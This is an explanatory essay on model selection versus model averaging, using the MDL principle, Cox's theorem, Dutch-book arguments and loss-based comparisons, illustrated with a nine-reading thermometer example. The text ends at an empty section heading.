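# Is the minimum-description-length model the best predictor? Model selection and model averaging under observation noise

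## Two ways to predict from noisy data

Model selection means choosing one explanation of a dataset from several candidates. Model averaging keeps all the candidates and combines their predictions, giving more weight to those that the data support. Both are ways to predict the next measurement when random error in the data lets quite different formulas fit about equally well. A common rule for selection is the minimum description length (MDL) principle, under which the best model is the one that gives the shortest complete description of the data.

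The rule has strong advocates in symbolic regression, the computer search for equations that fit data. *Fundamental limits to learning closed-form mathematical models from data* (Fajardo-Fontiveros, Reichardt and colleagues, 2022) derives the rule from the postulates of Cox's theorem, a result about rational degrees of belief. It reports that the formula the rule selects predicts almost optimally except at intermediate noise. One small example can illustrate nearly all the definitions needed to judge that claim.

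### Nine readings and two formulas

Suppose a thermometer in a closed room gives nine readings, one an hour, in degrees Celsius.

| Hour | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | 19.6 | 18.5 | 20.4 | 19.1 | 20.9 | 20.0 | 19.4 | 21.3 | 20.8 |

The temperature may be constant, y = a, or it may drift steadily, y = a + bx. Each is a model, meaning a formula with a fixed structure whose numbers (its parameters) may be free. The constant has one free parameter and the line has two.

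The readings scatter because the thermometer is imperfect. *Bayesian symbolic regression* (Guimerà and Sales-Pardo, 2025) uses the standard model, in which each outcome is the value of the true formula plus observation noise, a random error normally distributed with mean zero and standard deviation σ. If σ is 0.8 degrees, even someone who knew the true temperature exactly would miss the next reading by 0.8 degrees in root-mean-square terms, which is the irreducible error. A forecaster who has to guess the formula does worse. The expected squared error above σ² is the excess error, the only part that a better method can remove.

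The least-squares constant is 20.0 degrees. The least-squares line passes through 20.0 degrees at hour 5 and rises 0.20 degrees an hour. The squared errors add up to 6.88 for the constant and 4.44 for the line. Since a line with zero slope is a constant, the best-fitting line always fits at least as well as the best-fitting constant, so fit alone cannot settle the choice.

Probability theory weighs fit against flexibility with three quantities. The prior p(m) is the probability of a model before seeing the data. The marginal likelihood p(D|m) is the probability of the data D under the model, averaged over all values of its parameters, weighted by their prior probabilities. The posterior p(m|D) is the probability of the model given the data. The averaging in the marginal likelihood penalizes flexible models. As Guimerà and Sales-Pardo explain, a formula with many parameters may have one setting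 that fits the data very well and a large volume of settings that fit poorly, which lower the average.

The description length of a model is

L(m) = −ln p(D|m) − ln p(m),

and Bayes's rule connects it to the posterior in two lines:

p(m|D) = p(D|m) · p(m) / p(D)

−ln p(m|D) = L(m) + ln p(D)

The term ln p(D) is the same for every model, so the model with the smallest L(m) also has the highest posterior probability. Vitányi and Li start from the same two lines in *Minimum Description Length Induction, Bayesianism, and Kolmogorov Complexity*. Wallace and Boulton had already published the equivalence in 1968 in *An information measure for classification*, the paper that introduced message length to statistics.

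The word "length" is literal. Grünwald's *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle* builds the subject on a correspondence between codes and probabilities. For any probability distribution, some code uses −log₂ P(z) bits for outcome z, up to rounding, and every code corresponds to a distribution. Four equally likely messages take two bits each, and a message with a probability of one in a thousand takes about ten. So −ln p(m) is the length of the message that names the model, and −ln p(D|m) is the length of the message that sends the data to someone who already knows the model. Natural logarithms give these lengths in nats, at about 1.44 bits each. The identity is exact, but it only translates a statement about compression into one about probability, and doesn't establish how well the model with the shortest total description predicts.

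### The two description lengths

For most formulas the integral behind the marginal likelihood has no exact solution. Both groups of symbolic regression researchers therefore use the Bayesian information criterion, or BIC, a large-sample approximation to minus twice the log marginal likelihood:

BIC(m) = −2 ln p(D|m, θ̂) + (k + 1) ln N

L(m) ≈ BIC(m)/2 − ln p(m)

θ̂ is the set of best-fitting parameter values, k is the number of parameters in the formula and N is the number of data points; the extra 1 is for σ, which the forecaster also has to estimate. The approximation assumes that the likelihood has a sharp enough peak around θ̂ to be approximated by a bell curve, and that the prior over the parameters is smooth enough to be treated as flat across that peak.

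The penalty for complexity is thus (k + 1)/2 · ln N, or half of ln N for each parameter. N data points determine a parameter to within roughly σ/√N, so the number of values worth distinguishing grows as √N, and specifying one of them takes ½ ln N nats. Wallace and Boulton found that the mean of n measurements is best stated in steps of σ√(12/n). For the thermometer, with σ estimated at 0.87 under the constant formula, each step is about one degree. Stating the mean more finely would add more to the length of the message than it would save in encoding the readings.

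With normal noise, the fit term is (N/2)·[ln 2π + ln(S/N) + 1], where S is the sum of squared residuals. If each formula has a prior probability of one half, the sums are as follows.

| | Constant | Line |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of squared misses, S | 6.88 | 4.44 |
| Fit term | 11.56 | 9.59 |
| Penalty, (k + 1)/2 · ln 9 | 2.20 | 3.30 |
| Cost of naming the model, ln 2 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Description length, L | 14.45 | 13.58 |
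| Posterior probability | 0.29 | 0.71 |
| Prediction for hour 12 | 20.0 | 21.4 |

Each model's posterior probability is e^(−L), rescaled so that the two add up to one. The line's description is 0.87 nats shorter, so it is the MDL model. The line alone predicts 21.4 degrees for hour 12, while averaging the two models' predictions, weighted by posterior probability, gives 0.29 × 20.0 + 0.71 × 21.4 = 21.0 degrees.

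Both figures come from plug-in predictions, which use one best estimate of the parameters in each formula instead of an average over them. With flat parameter priors, a full average would not change the two central values, but it would change the spread of the forecast. With the parameters and σ held at their best estimates, the line alone gives a standard deviation of 0.70 degrees for the new reading. Averaging the two formulas gives 0.99, because the average includes the chance that the line is the wrong formula.

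The two methods also respond differently to small changes in the inputs. Raising the prior probability of the constant from 70% to 71% switches the MDL model from the line to the constant. This lowers the MDL prediction by 1.4 degrees but changes the averaged prediction by less than 0.02 degrees.

BIC is a large-sample approximation, and nine readings are few for it. If every slope between −1 and +1 degree an hour is equally likely beforehand, and the mean temperature and ln σ have the same flat priors under both formulas, the integral can be solved exactly and the constant has a posterior probability of 56%. If the slopes are restricted to ±0.5, the line is ahead again, at 60%. The more probable formula in this dataset therefore depends on the parameter prior, which BIC leaves out.

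BIC also leaves out the shape of a formula. Grünwald recounts an experiment by Myung, Balasubramanian and Pitt on two laws of perception, Stevens's y = ax^b and Fechner's y = a ln(x + b). They generated samples of four points from Fechner's law and fitted both laws to each sample. Stevens's law fitted better in 67% of the samples. Because both laws have two parameters, BIC with equal priors would have wrongly selected Stevens's law in that 67%.

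More data or less noise usually removes such ambiguity. Guimerà and Sales-Pardo tested the choice between a constant and a line on simulated data, with 10, 100 or 1,000 points and σ from 0.05 to 50. When the true model was a line with slope 4.1, their search program, which scores all kinds of closed-form expressions by description length, generally found it. At high noise the program selected a formula that was too simple, but it differed from the true one by very little compared with σ, so the two would have predicted almost equally well. When the true model was a constant, the program always found it, whereas PySR, a popular program that balances error and complexity by rule of thumb, always selected something more complicated.

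These results favour the shortest description over a rule of thumb, but they include no comparison with averaging. Guimerà and Sales-Pardo write that predicting from the most plausible model is "just an approximation", because that model's posterior probability is generally far below one. They liken it to predicting the properties of a physical system from its lowest-energy configuration alone.

### Several methods under one name

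Statisticians use "MDL" for a family of methods, some of which are not Bayesian. Wallace and Boulton proposed that the best way to sort things into classes is the one that allows the shortest record of all the measurements, where the record first describes the classes and then how far each thing departs from the average of its class. Their approach grew into the minimum message length principle. It always uses a two-part message, with the hypothesis first and the data second, and minimizes the average message length under a subjective prior.

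Jorma Rissanen, who coined the term MDL, published his own two-part code in 1978. For large samples, its length is −log p(D|θ̂) + (k/2) log n. In the same year, Gideon Schwarz derived the same expression, now known as BIC, from Bayesian model selection. Rissanen sometimes called it the "MDL criterion", so many people think MDL and BIC are the same. Grünwald disagrees. The BIC formula drops terms that stay constant as n grows, and these can matter a lot in small samples. It also holds only when the number of parameters is fixed, which is not the case in a search through ever larger formulas.

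Later versions replace the two-part message with a universal code. *Minimum Description Length Revisited* (Grünwald and Roos, 2019) describes this as assigning each model a single distribution over datasets that gives high probability to the data whenever some setting of the model's parameters does. The marginal likelihood is one such distribution. Another, normalised maximum likelihood, divides the best-fit probability of the observed data by the sum of the best-fit probabilities of all datasets that might have occurred. The logarithm of that sum, written COMP, measures how much the model could have fitted, including noise. Normalised maximum likelihood has the smallest worst-case regret, which is the extra code length compared with the best parameter setting in hindsight, and its definition needs no prior over the parameters. However, the sum is infinite for a normal distribution whose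 mean can lie anywhere, which is the thermometer's constant formula with σ known, so the user must restrict the range or add a weighting of parameter values.

These methods always agree with the posterior if the universal distribution is the marginal likelihood, by the identity above. For well-behaved families such as the normal and the Poisson, normalised maximum likelihood gets closer to the marginal likelihood as the sample grows if the parameter prior is the Jeffreys prior, which spreads probability evenly over distinguishable parameter values. With other smooth priors, the two code lengths differ by a bounded amount, while the gap in fit between a right and a wrong model typically grows in proportion to n, so both methods select the same model in large samples. In small samples they may select different models, as the two slope priors for the thermometer suggest.

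The term MDL is still used loosely for several different methods. *Theory as data compression* (2026), on model evaluation in economics, adds COMP to a fit term. *Are you sure?* (2026), a survey of uncertainty in symbolic regression, describes a code length that uses the likelihood at the best fit instead of the marginal likelihood in the definition of L(m). *Prediction Under Imperfect Compression* (2026) treats MDL as a rule for sequential prediction that selects a model again after each observation and uses it to predict the next symbol. MDL can even be a form of averaging because, as Grünwald and Roos point out, a universal distribution used directly for prediction is generally a mixture. The claim of near-optimal prediction concerns only the single model with the smallest L(m).

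### Which error, and which average

At hour 12 the MDL prediction for the thermometer is 21.4 and the averaged prediction is 21.0. Which is better depends on how fast the room's temperature is really drifting. Suppose the true temperature was 20.0 at hour 5. If the true drift is 0.2 degrees an hour, the MDL prediction is almost exactly right and the averaged one has an excess squared error of 0.16. If the drift is 0.1, the excess errors are 0.51 for MDL and 0.09 for averaging, and with no drift they are 1.99 and 0.99. The MDL prediction is better whenever the drift exceeds about 0.17 degrees an hour. Because the true drift varies from case to case, the two methods have to be ranked by their average performance over many cases, not on a single dataset.

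A prediction method can be judged by its average performance over the datasets that a single true formula might produce, or over different true formulas as well, each weighted by its prior probability. Fajardo-Fontiveros and colleagues call probabilistic model selection optimal for the second kind of average, when the true models are drawn from the prior that the forecaster uses. Rissanen's followers instead consider the worst case over all datasets, so they need not assume that any model is true.

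How much the choice of formula matters also depends on the input. Both thermometer formulas give 20.0 at hour 5, so the choice doesn't change the prediction there, but beyond hour 9 their predictions grow steadily further apart.

Fajardo-Fontiveros and colleagues measure prediction error by the root-mean-square error, which includes the irreducible error and so cannot on average fall below σ. Over hours 1 to 9, the mean squared difference between the MDL and averaged predictions is 0.024, and the noise variance is 0.64. An excess error of 0.024 would raise the root-mean-square error only from 0.80 to 0.81. A method can therefore have a root-mean-square error close to the minimum and still have several times the excess error of its rival.

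Whether averaging predicts better than the best single hypothesis can depend on how predictions are scored. In an example from Vitányi and Li, a coin lands heads with probability 1/3 or 2/3, and the evidence so far gives these possibilities probabilities of 2/3 and 1/3, respectively. The best single hypothesis gives heads a probability of 1/3, while averaging gives 4/9. Both methods therefore predict tails on the next toss and do equally well if only that prediction is scored. Averaging does better under log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that a forecast gave to what happened. If the averaged probabilities are used to calculate expected loss, it is 0.687 nats for the 4/9 forecast and 0.714 for the 1/3 forecast.

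The last condition is whether the candidate models include the true one. Statisticians call the problem M-closed if they do and M-open if every candidate may be wrong. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) treats science as generally M-open. It therefore recommends weighting models by how well they forecast held-out data for prediction, and using message length to pick out a compact law to test.

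To find which method predicts best, we can compare them on the same N noisy outcomes, with the same set of models and the same prior. One method predicts new outcomes from the model with the smallest L(m), and the other from the posterior-weighted average of all the models. We can then compare their excess squared errors, or their log losses, over new inputs and repeated datasets in three cases: the truth is drawn from the prior, the truth is one fixed model in the set, or the truth is not in the set.

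## What Cox's theorem proves about choosing a model

The case for selecting the MDL model rests on a theorem that the physicist Richard Cox published in 1946. Cox concluded that anyone who assigns numbers to uncertain statements and wants those numbers to agree with ordinary logic must follow the rules of probability. E. T. Jaynes later built a textbook, *Probability Theory: The Logic of Science* (2003), on this result. Fajardo-Fontiveros and colleagues go further, arguing that any method that selects a model other than the MDL model violates Cox's postulates.

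### The postulates

Let (A|X) stand for the plausibility of a statement A, such as "the temperature in the room is constant", given the information X. Cox never listed all the assumptions in one place, so later writers have had to reconstruct them. Van Horn (2003), in *Constructing a logic of plausible inference*, arrives at four main ones, plus a technical condition that comes up below:

- A plausibility is a single real number, and a higher number means more plausible.
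- Plausibilities agree with logic. Logically equivalent statements are equally plausible, and a statement that is true in every possible case has the highest plausibility.
- The plausibility of "not A" depends only on the plausibility of A, through a fixed function S that never rises when the plausibility of A rises.
- The plausibility of "A and B" depends only on how plausible B is and how plausible A would be if B were true. In symbols, (A and B|X) = F[(A|B,X), (B|X)], where F is a fixed, continuous function that increases with both inputs.

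The plausibility of "A and B" can't be calculated from the separate plausibilities of A and B alone. In one toss of a fair coin, heads and tails are equally plausible, so such a calculation would make "heads and heads" as plausible as "heads and tails". But "heads and heads" is just heads, while "heads and tails" is impossible. Van Horn uses arguments of this kind to eliminate five of the nine possible sets of inputs for F, and admits that simplicity is the main reason for preferring the set used here over the other three that remain.

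The use of a single number has drawn more criticism. Glenn Shafer's theory of belief functions gives each statement one number for belief and another for doubt, so someone who knows nothing about a question can assign low values to both. Van Horn defends the single number partly because it is the simplest option and partly because two-number theories have no equally simple rule for making decisions.

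### How the rules of probability follow

The statement "A and B and C" can be split as "A" and "B and C", or as "A and B" and "C". Both are the same statement, so both routes must lead to the same plausibility. With x = (A|B,C,X), y = (B|C,X) and z = (C|X), this gives the associativity equation:

F(x, F(y, z)) = F(F(x, y), z)

The mathematician János Aczél proved that every continuous, increasing solution is addition on a different scale. That is, some increasing function g satisfies g(F(x, y)) = g(x) + g(y). Setting w = e^g turns the sum into a product:

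w(A and B|X) = w(A|B,X) · w(B|X)

This is the product rule of probability. It also implies that certainty must have the value 1. If A is certain, "A and B" is equivalent to B, so w(B|X) must equal w(A|B,X) · w(B|X), which requires w(A|B,X) to be 1. A similar argument gives impossibility the value 0.

Any positive power of w obeys the product rule too, so one more choice is necessary. At some point on the scale, a statement and its negation are equally plausible, and the convention is to choose the power that puts this point at ½. On the new scale, let y be the value of B and x the value of "A and B". Working out "B and not A" in two ways then gives an equation for S:

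y · S(x/y) = S(x) · S(S(y)/S(x))

If S(x) = 1 − x, both sides equal y − x. The logician Jeff Paris proved that no other function works under the other conditions. The values of A and "not A" therefore add up to one, and the sum rule follows. *Uncertainty quantification in mechanics* (2026) presents probability as the only consistent extension of logic to partial truths, up to a constant exponent, the power chosen above.

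In model selection, A can be "m is the true model" and B can be "the data are D". Applying the product rule in both orders gives p(m|D) · p(D) = p(D|m) · p(m), which is Bayes's rule. Cox's theorem therefore supports the formula for computing a model's posterior probability from its prior and marginal likelihood.

### A gap in the proof and several ways to close it

Aczél's result requires the associativity equation to hold for all values of x, y and z. The argument above shows only that it holds for values that some statements A, B and C have, and a problem with finitely many possible cases has only finitely many such values. Halpern (2011), in *A Counterexample to Theorems of Cox and Fine*, first published in 1999, used this gap to build a counterexample with twelve possible cases.

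Halpern's plausibilities are almost ordinary probabilities. Each case has a weight, and the plausibility of an event is its share of the total weight of the cases still open. Halpern then moves an amount of weight proportional to a small number δ from one case to another, but only when both of them and a certain third case are still open. In the resulting example, F(5/11, 11/19) = 5/19 and F(3/5, 5/11) = 3/11, so associativity would require F(3/5, 5/19) = F(3/11, 11/19). But the left side is (3 − δ)/19 and the right side is 3/19. No change of scale can therefore turn these plausibilities into probabilities, even though S(x) = 1 − x and F is smooth and increases with both inputs whenever they are positive.

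Cox noticed the problem in 1946 and assumed that the equation holds everywhere. Halpern acknowledges this in *Cox's Theorem Revisited* but finds that the assumption makes the theorem less convincing. A proof for finite problems must then also assume that the equation for S holds at all values, which Halpern finds hard to see as a natural requirement.

Paris's 1994 proof closes the gap by assuming that the plausibilities of actual statements come arbitrarily close to every possible triple of values. No finite problem meets that condition, not even the roll of two dice, as Terenin and Draper (2015) point out in *Cox's Theorem and the Jaynesian Interpretation of Probability*. Van Horn defends a similar condition by arguing that rules of reasoning should work for every problem, and that even a finite problem allows infinitely many states of information. For example, the plausibility that an atom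 will decay within an hour depends on its half-life, which could have any value. Halpern objects that all such conditions rule out a scale of belief with finitely many levels.

Terenin and Draper instead require that the rules still work if the same situation repeats. If an event is neither certain nor impossible, the plausibility that it happens in all n repetitions approaches that of an impossible event as n grows. Repetition thus provides the range of plausibility values that a single finite problem lacks, so the theorem applies to finite problems such as rolling dice.

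*From Propositional Logic to Plausible Reasoning* (Van Horn, 2017) gives a newer proof that doesn't need S, F or even real numbers. It assumes four conditions: equivalent statements are interchangeable, defining a new term changes no plausibility, irrelevant information changes no plausibility, and A is strictly less plausible than B if A implies B but B doesn't imply A. These conditions force the plausibility of A to equal the fraction of cases consistent with the premise in which A is true, where a case labels each basic statement true or false. The proof covers only finite problems, and the premise must include all background information.

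Halpern's counterexample matters little in symbolic regression, where the number of formulas is unlimited and measurements vary continuously. The harder questions are where the prior comes from and what a forecaster should do with the posterior.

### The postulates do not supply the prior

In the versions with S and F, the postulates only restrict how plausibilities relate to one another, so any prior over models satisfies them if its probabilities add up to one. Terenin and Draper distinguish uncertainty about the parameters, about the model and about the system of reasoning, and Cox's theorem removes only the last of these.

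The 2017 proof gives exact probabilities, but they depend on how the premise is written. If the premise is that exactly one of "constant" and "line" is true, each has a probability of 1/2. If the premise instead splits "line" into "rising line" and "falling line", the probability of "constant" drops to 1/3.

For the thermometer, the way the forecaster lists the formulas changes the MDL model. In the exact calculation with two formulas and slopes up to ±1, the constant had the highest probability, 56%. If the forecaster instead lists rising and falling lines separately and gives all three formulas equal priors, the rising line has 58%, the constant 39% and the falling line 3%. Both calculations satisfy all of Cox's postulates.

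Shafer raised the same difficulty with a question about life near the star Sirius. Someone who treats "life" and "no life" as equally likely gives life a probability of 1/2. If they split "no life" into "planets without life" and "no planets" and treat all three possibilities as equally likely, the probability of life falls to 1/3. Van Horn replies that the two lists express different information, since the longer one includes the knowledge that life needs planets. This removes the contradiction, but the forecaster still has to choose a list, and Van Horn concedes that Bayesians have no agreed way to represent ignorance.

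Equal weighting has another drawback, and Van Horn notes that the philosopher Rudolf Carnap explicitly rejected it. If the premise contains no link between the tosses of a coin, the probability of heads is still exactly 1/2 after two heads in a row. A forecaster can then learn from data only through links in the premise, such as a list of formulas that might have produced the readings.

The prior matters most when data are scarce. In *Parsimonious Inference*, Duersch and Catanach (2021) accept Cox's theorem as the foundation of rational belief, but call the prior the dominant source of uncertainty in predictions from very limited data. One of their examples fits a degree-20 polynomial to 12 points. The polynomial has 21 coefficients, so there are at least nine independent ways to change them without affecting the fit. Only the prior can favour one of these equally good fits over another.

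Guimerà and Sales-Pardo base their prior over formulas on a collection of existing ones. The prior matches the collection in the average number of times each operation, such as addition or the sine, appears in a formula, and in how much that number varies. Otherwise it spreads probability as evenly as possible. In a preprint of their paper, they write that this choice is "in a sense" arbitrary, but that anyone can at least inspect it. The approach is still optimal only if the true models come from the forecaster's prior. A simulation can meet this condition by drawing its true models from that prior, but nobody knows the right distribution for the laws behind real data.

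### From a posterior to a choice

Suppose the forecaster has chosen a prior and, using BIC, gives the line a probability of 0.71 and the constant 0.29. Cox's postulates apply to the plausibility of statements, and selecting a model is an action, so the forecaster can accept both probabilities and still report the constant without violating any postulate. Whether that choice is sensible depends on a loss function, which measures how bad each action would be in each possible case.

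The simplest loss function for naming a model is 0-1 loss. Naming the true model costs nothing, and naming any other costs 1, however close it is to the truth. The expected loss of naming m is then the total probability of all the other models:

expected loss of naming m = 1 − p(m|D)

The expected loss is smallest for the model with the highest posterior probability, which is the MDL model. For the thermometer, it is 0.29 for naming the line and 0.71 for naming the constant. So the MDL model is the best choice if the only aim is to name the true model and all errors are equally bad.

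Different costs can reverse the choice. A false report of drift might cost four times as much as a missed drift if it leads to a needless repair of the heating. Reporting the line then has an expected cost of 4 × 0.29 = 1.16, while the expected cost of reporting the constant is still 0.71. With these costs, the forecaster should report the constant unless the probability of the line exceeds 0.8.

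Because 0-1 loss ignores how wrong a model is, it can be a poor guide to prediction. Suppose three formulas have posterior probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, and the last two trace almost the same curve. Under 0-1 loss the best choice is the first, although there is a 60% chance that the truth lies near the curve the other two share. Under squared error or log loss, the best forecast is the posterior-weighted average of all three formulas' predictions.

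The statement by Fajardo-Fontiveros and colleagues is therefore true only in a narrow sense. Given a prior, an exact posterior and 0-1 loss, selecting any model other than the MDL model is a decision-making mistake, but it does not breach Cox's postulates. Someone would breach them by accepting the prior and likelihoods that make the constant less probable while claiming that it is the more probable formula.

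The paper does note that BIC makes its calculation approximate, and in a sample as small as the thermometer's, the approximation can change which formula is selected. It also says that averaging over models gives the best possible predictions for unseen data. Its claim that the MDL model predicts almost as well therefore rests on its simulations, not on Cox's theorem.

Duersch and Catanach also start from Cox's theorem but give nearly the opposite advice. They argue that the purpose of inference is to keep many explanations, each weighted by its plausibility, and that rational predictions come from averaging over the posterior. The theorem is compatible with both practices because they differ in their loss function.

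### Consistency, compression and Dutch books

Guimerà and Sales-Pardo give several further arguments for the Bayesian approach. They begin with an oracle that knows everything there is to know about a biased die. It always bets on the most probable side, and no player can do better on average. If a six has a probability of 25% and every other side 15%, six is the best bet when only a correct guess wins, which is 0-1 loss again. If the penalty were instead the squared difference between guess and roll, the average penalty would be 8.25 for guessing six but only 3.19 for guessing 3.75.

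They argue from consistency that, with enough data, the probability that the Bayesian approach selects the true model approaches one, as long as the prior doesn't exclude that model. A method that selects a different model in this limit is almost certainly wrong. But in the same limit, averaging puts nearly all its weight on the true model, so its predictions converge with those of the selected model. The limit also doesn't determine which rule to use for small samples. Doubling the BIC penalty would lead to selecting the constant for the nine thermometer readings, but with enough data that rule would also select the correct formula of the two.

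The argument from compression is that choosing any model other than the minimum-description-length one gives a longer description of the data. This is true by definition if the message has to name a single model. If it doesn't, a code based on the weighted mixture of all the models is shorter. With the BIC values for the thermometer, the best message that names a formula takes 13.58 nats, while the mixture takes −ln(e^(−14.45) + e^(−13.58)) = 13.23 nats. If shorter is better, the compression argument favours averaging the models over choosing one.

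The last argument goes back to Bruno de Finetti, who treated probabilities as betting prices. *Redesigning quantum theory* (2026) defines the probability of an event as the price at which a gambler would buy or sell a ticket that pays $1 if the event happens. Suppose a forecaster prices the ticket on the constant at 29 cents and the ticket on the line at 80 cents, and accepts that exactly one formula is true. An opponent can sell the forecaster both tickets for $1.09, pay out $1 whichever formula is true, and keep 9 cents. If the two prices added up to less than $1, the opponent would profit by buying both tickets instead. A set of bets that guarantees a loss is called a Dutch book.

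The product rule follows from a ticket on A that is valid only if B happens. It costs P(A|B), which the seller refunds if B doesn't happen. A $1 ticket on "A and B", together with a ticket that pays P(A|B) if B doesn't happen, has exactly the same payoffs. The prices must therefore match:

P(A|B) = P(A and B) + P(A|B) · [1 − P(B)]

This simplifies to P(A and B) = P(A|B) · P(B).

Guimerà and Sales-Pardo conclude that anyone who bets on models using other plausibilities is certain to lose money. The argument applies to the prices of all the models together, not to the choice of one. A forecaster who chooses the constant but keeps the prices at 29 and 71 cents avoids this guaranteed loss.

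The argument even counts against treating the MDL model as certain. Suppose that before taking the readings, the forecaster sells the opponent a ticket on the line for 71 cents, to be refunded unless exactly these nine readings occur. If they do occur and the forecaster then treats the line as certain, then to be consistent the forecaster should be willing to buy the ticket back for $1. The opponent makes 29 cents whichever formula is true. This fits Guimerà and Sales-Pardo's own view that prediction from one model is only an approximation.

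### Selecting a simple model without believing it

All these arguments assume that one of the candidate models is true, an assumption Rissanen rejected. Grünwald explains that Rissanen saw a model as a language for describing regularities in data, and noise as the part of the message left over once those regularities are described. On this view, p(m) reflects only a choice of code and need not be anyone's degree of belief.

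Grünwald describes MDL's preference for simple models in small samples as a strategy, which can be clever or stupid but not true or false. He is responding to critics who have said that MDL assumes simple models are more likely to be true. Suppose outcomes follow y = e^x plus noise, with x between −1 and 1, and the candidates are all polynomials, so none of them is true. With few data points, a low-degree polynomial typically predicts far better than the best-fitting high-degree one, which mostly follows the noise. As the data accumulate, MDL selects higher degrees, and with high probability the selected curve approaches e^x over the whole interval.

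Cox's theorem can't justify this use of MDL. A forecaster who knows that every polynomial is false must give each one zero probability of being the true model, and every choice is then equally bad under 0-1 loss. Grünwald still wants a method to find the true model when it is among the candidates, but only as a sanity check. In the polynomial example, the measure of success is the largest gap between the selected curve and e^x, which makes sense even though no candidate is true.

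## What it costs to predict from one model instead of the average

The MDL model is the best choice under 0-1 loss, but under squared error or log loss the best forecast is the posterior-weighted average. The extra loss from using the MDL model instead of the average has an exact formula.

### The cost under squared error

Suppose model k predicts f_k for the next outcome and has posterior probability w_k. The averaged prediction is f̄ = Σ w_k f_k. If model k is true, the outcome is f_k plus noise, so a forecaster who predicts some number a has an expected squared error of σ² + (a − f_k)². Weighting this by the posterior gives

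expected error of a = σ² + Σ w_k (a − f_k)²

Now split a − f_k into (a − f̄) + (f̄ − f_k) and square it. The cross term is 2(a − f̄) · Σ w_k (f̄ − f_k), which is zero because f̄ is the weighted mean of the f_k. This leaves

expected error of a = σ² + Σ w_k (f_k − f̄)² + (a − f̄)²

The middle term measures how much the models' predictions differ, and no forecaster with the same data and prior can reduce it. Only (a − f̄)² depends on the forecaster's choice, so predicting from the MDL model instead of the average adds exactly (f_MDL − f̄)² to the expected squared error.

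For the thermometer at hour 12, with σ = 0.8, noise contributes an irreducible 0.64 to the expected squared error, and the disagreement between the two formulas adds 0.41. Averaging therefore has an expected squared error of 1.05. Predicting from the line alone increases this error by 0.17, and predicting from the constant alone increases it by 0.99.

The cost is easier to interpret after one more step. Let w be the posterior probability of the MDL model and g the average prediction of all the other models. Then f_MDL − f̄ = (1 − w)(f_MDL − g), and

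cost of the MDL model = (1 − w)² · (f_MDL − g)²

Predicting from one model is much worse than predicting from the average only when we are unsure which model is right and the plausible models make different predictions. Kass and Raftery (1995) reach the same conclusion: using one model may be reasonable if its posterior probability is close to one, or if the plausible models make similar predictions.

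The formula also implies that the MDL model's excess error is at most 1/w times that of averaging. The excess error of averaging is w(1 − w)(f_MDL − g)², plus a term for disagreement among the other models. The excess error of the MDL model is (1 − w)(f_MDL − g)² plus the same term. At a posterior probability of 95%, the MDL model's excess error is at most about 5% larger, but at 10% it could be ten times as large. In symbolic regression, the top formula's probability is usually far below one, so the bound alone doesn't guarantee that the MDL model predicts nearly as well as the average.

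### The most probable model may be a poor single choice

Suppose the three formulas from earlier, with posterior probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, predict 1, 0 and 0. Their average is 0.4. Predicting 1, as the most probable model does, adds (1 − 0.4)² = 0.36 to the error of averaging, while predicting 0 adds only 0.4² = 0.16. The disagreement term is 0.24, so the excess errors are 0.24 for averaging, 0.40 for either of the less probable models and 0.60 for the MDL model. Someone who has to predict from one model would therefore do better with either of the two that agree.

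With two models, the more probable one always predicts better. Using either one instead of the average adds expected squared error equal to the squared gap between the two predictions times the squared probability of the other model. *Optimal Predictive Model Selection* (Barbieri and Berger, 2004) shows that with three or more models, one can learn essentially nothing about which predicts best from the posterior probabilities alone. Suppose the predictions are 0, 1 and 2, with probabilities of 0.45, 0.10 and 0.45. The average is 1, so using the least probable model adds no error, while using either of the others adds 1.

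### The cost under log loss

Log loss scores a whole probability forecast instead of a single number. Madigan and Raftery (1994), in *Model Selection and Accounting for Model Uncertainty in Graphical Models*, showed that averaging has the lowest expected log loss as well. Let p_k(y) be the probability that model k gives to outcome y, and let p̄(y) = Σ w_k p_k(y) be the average. According to the posterior, outcomes occur with the probabilities p̄. A forecaster who announces the distribution q then has an expected log loss of

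−Σ p̄(y) ln q(y) = −Σ p̄(y) ln p̄(y) + Σ p̄(y) ln [p̄(y)/q(y)]

Only the last sum depends on q. It is the relative entropy D(p̄‖q), a measure of how far q is from p̄, and it can't be negative. Since ln t ≤ t − 1 for every positive t,

−D(p̄‖q) = Σ p̄(y) ln [q(y)/p̄(y)] ≤ Σ p̄(y) [q(y)/p̄(y) − 1] ≤ 0

The last step holds because the probabilities in p̄ sum to one and those in q sum to at most one. Equality requires q = p̄. Predicting from the MDL model instead of the average therefore raises the expected log loss by D(p̄‖p_MDL). For continuous outcomes, integrals replace the sums.

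Clarke and Yao (2023), in *A Cheat Sheet for Bayesian Prediction*, give a version of this proof that also isolates the unavoidable loss from not knowing which hypothesis is true. This loss equals the information that the next outcome is expected to provide about the true hypothesis, and it corresponds to disagreement under squared error. For the coin that lands heads with probability 1/3 or 2/3, the expected log loss of the best single hypothesis was 0.714 nats. Of this, 0.637 comes from the randomness of the toss, 0.050 from unavoidable ignorance about the coin, and 0.027 from choosing one hypothesis instead of averaging.

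If the noise is normal and the models' predictions differ by much less than its standard deviation σ, predicting from the MDL model (f_MDL) instead of the average (f̄) raises the expected log loss by about (f_MDL − f̄)²/2σ², so log loss and squared error rank the models alike. The two measures can differ sharply when a model gives a rare event a probability near zero. Suppose a model with a posterior probability of 90% gives a 0.1% chance of a boiler failure this winter, and its rival gives 20%. The average is 2.09%. Using the more probable model alone raises the expected squared error by about 2%, but raises the expected log loss by 43%, from 0.102 to 0.145 nats.

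The averaged probability of any outcome is at least w times the probability under the MDL model, so averaging can never score more than −ln w nats worse than the MDL model, which is 0.11 nats in the boiler example. There is no similar limit on how much worse the MDL model can score than the average, and if the boiler fails, it scores 3.0 nats worse.

With equal priors, the MDL model is the one that would have forecast the existing data best under log loss. Heckerman and Meek (2013) explain why in *Models and Selection Criteria for Regression and Classification*. The log marginal likelihood is a sum of scores for successive forecasts, starting with the log probability of the first reading, then of the second given the first, and so on. But the model that forecast past readings best may not forecast the next one best. In the example with predictions of 1, 0 and 0, if σ is large compared with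 the gap between the predictions, the most probable model is again the worst choice. Using it instead of the average adds more than twice as much log loss as using either of the others.

### How the cost depends on noise

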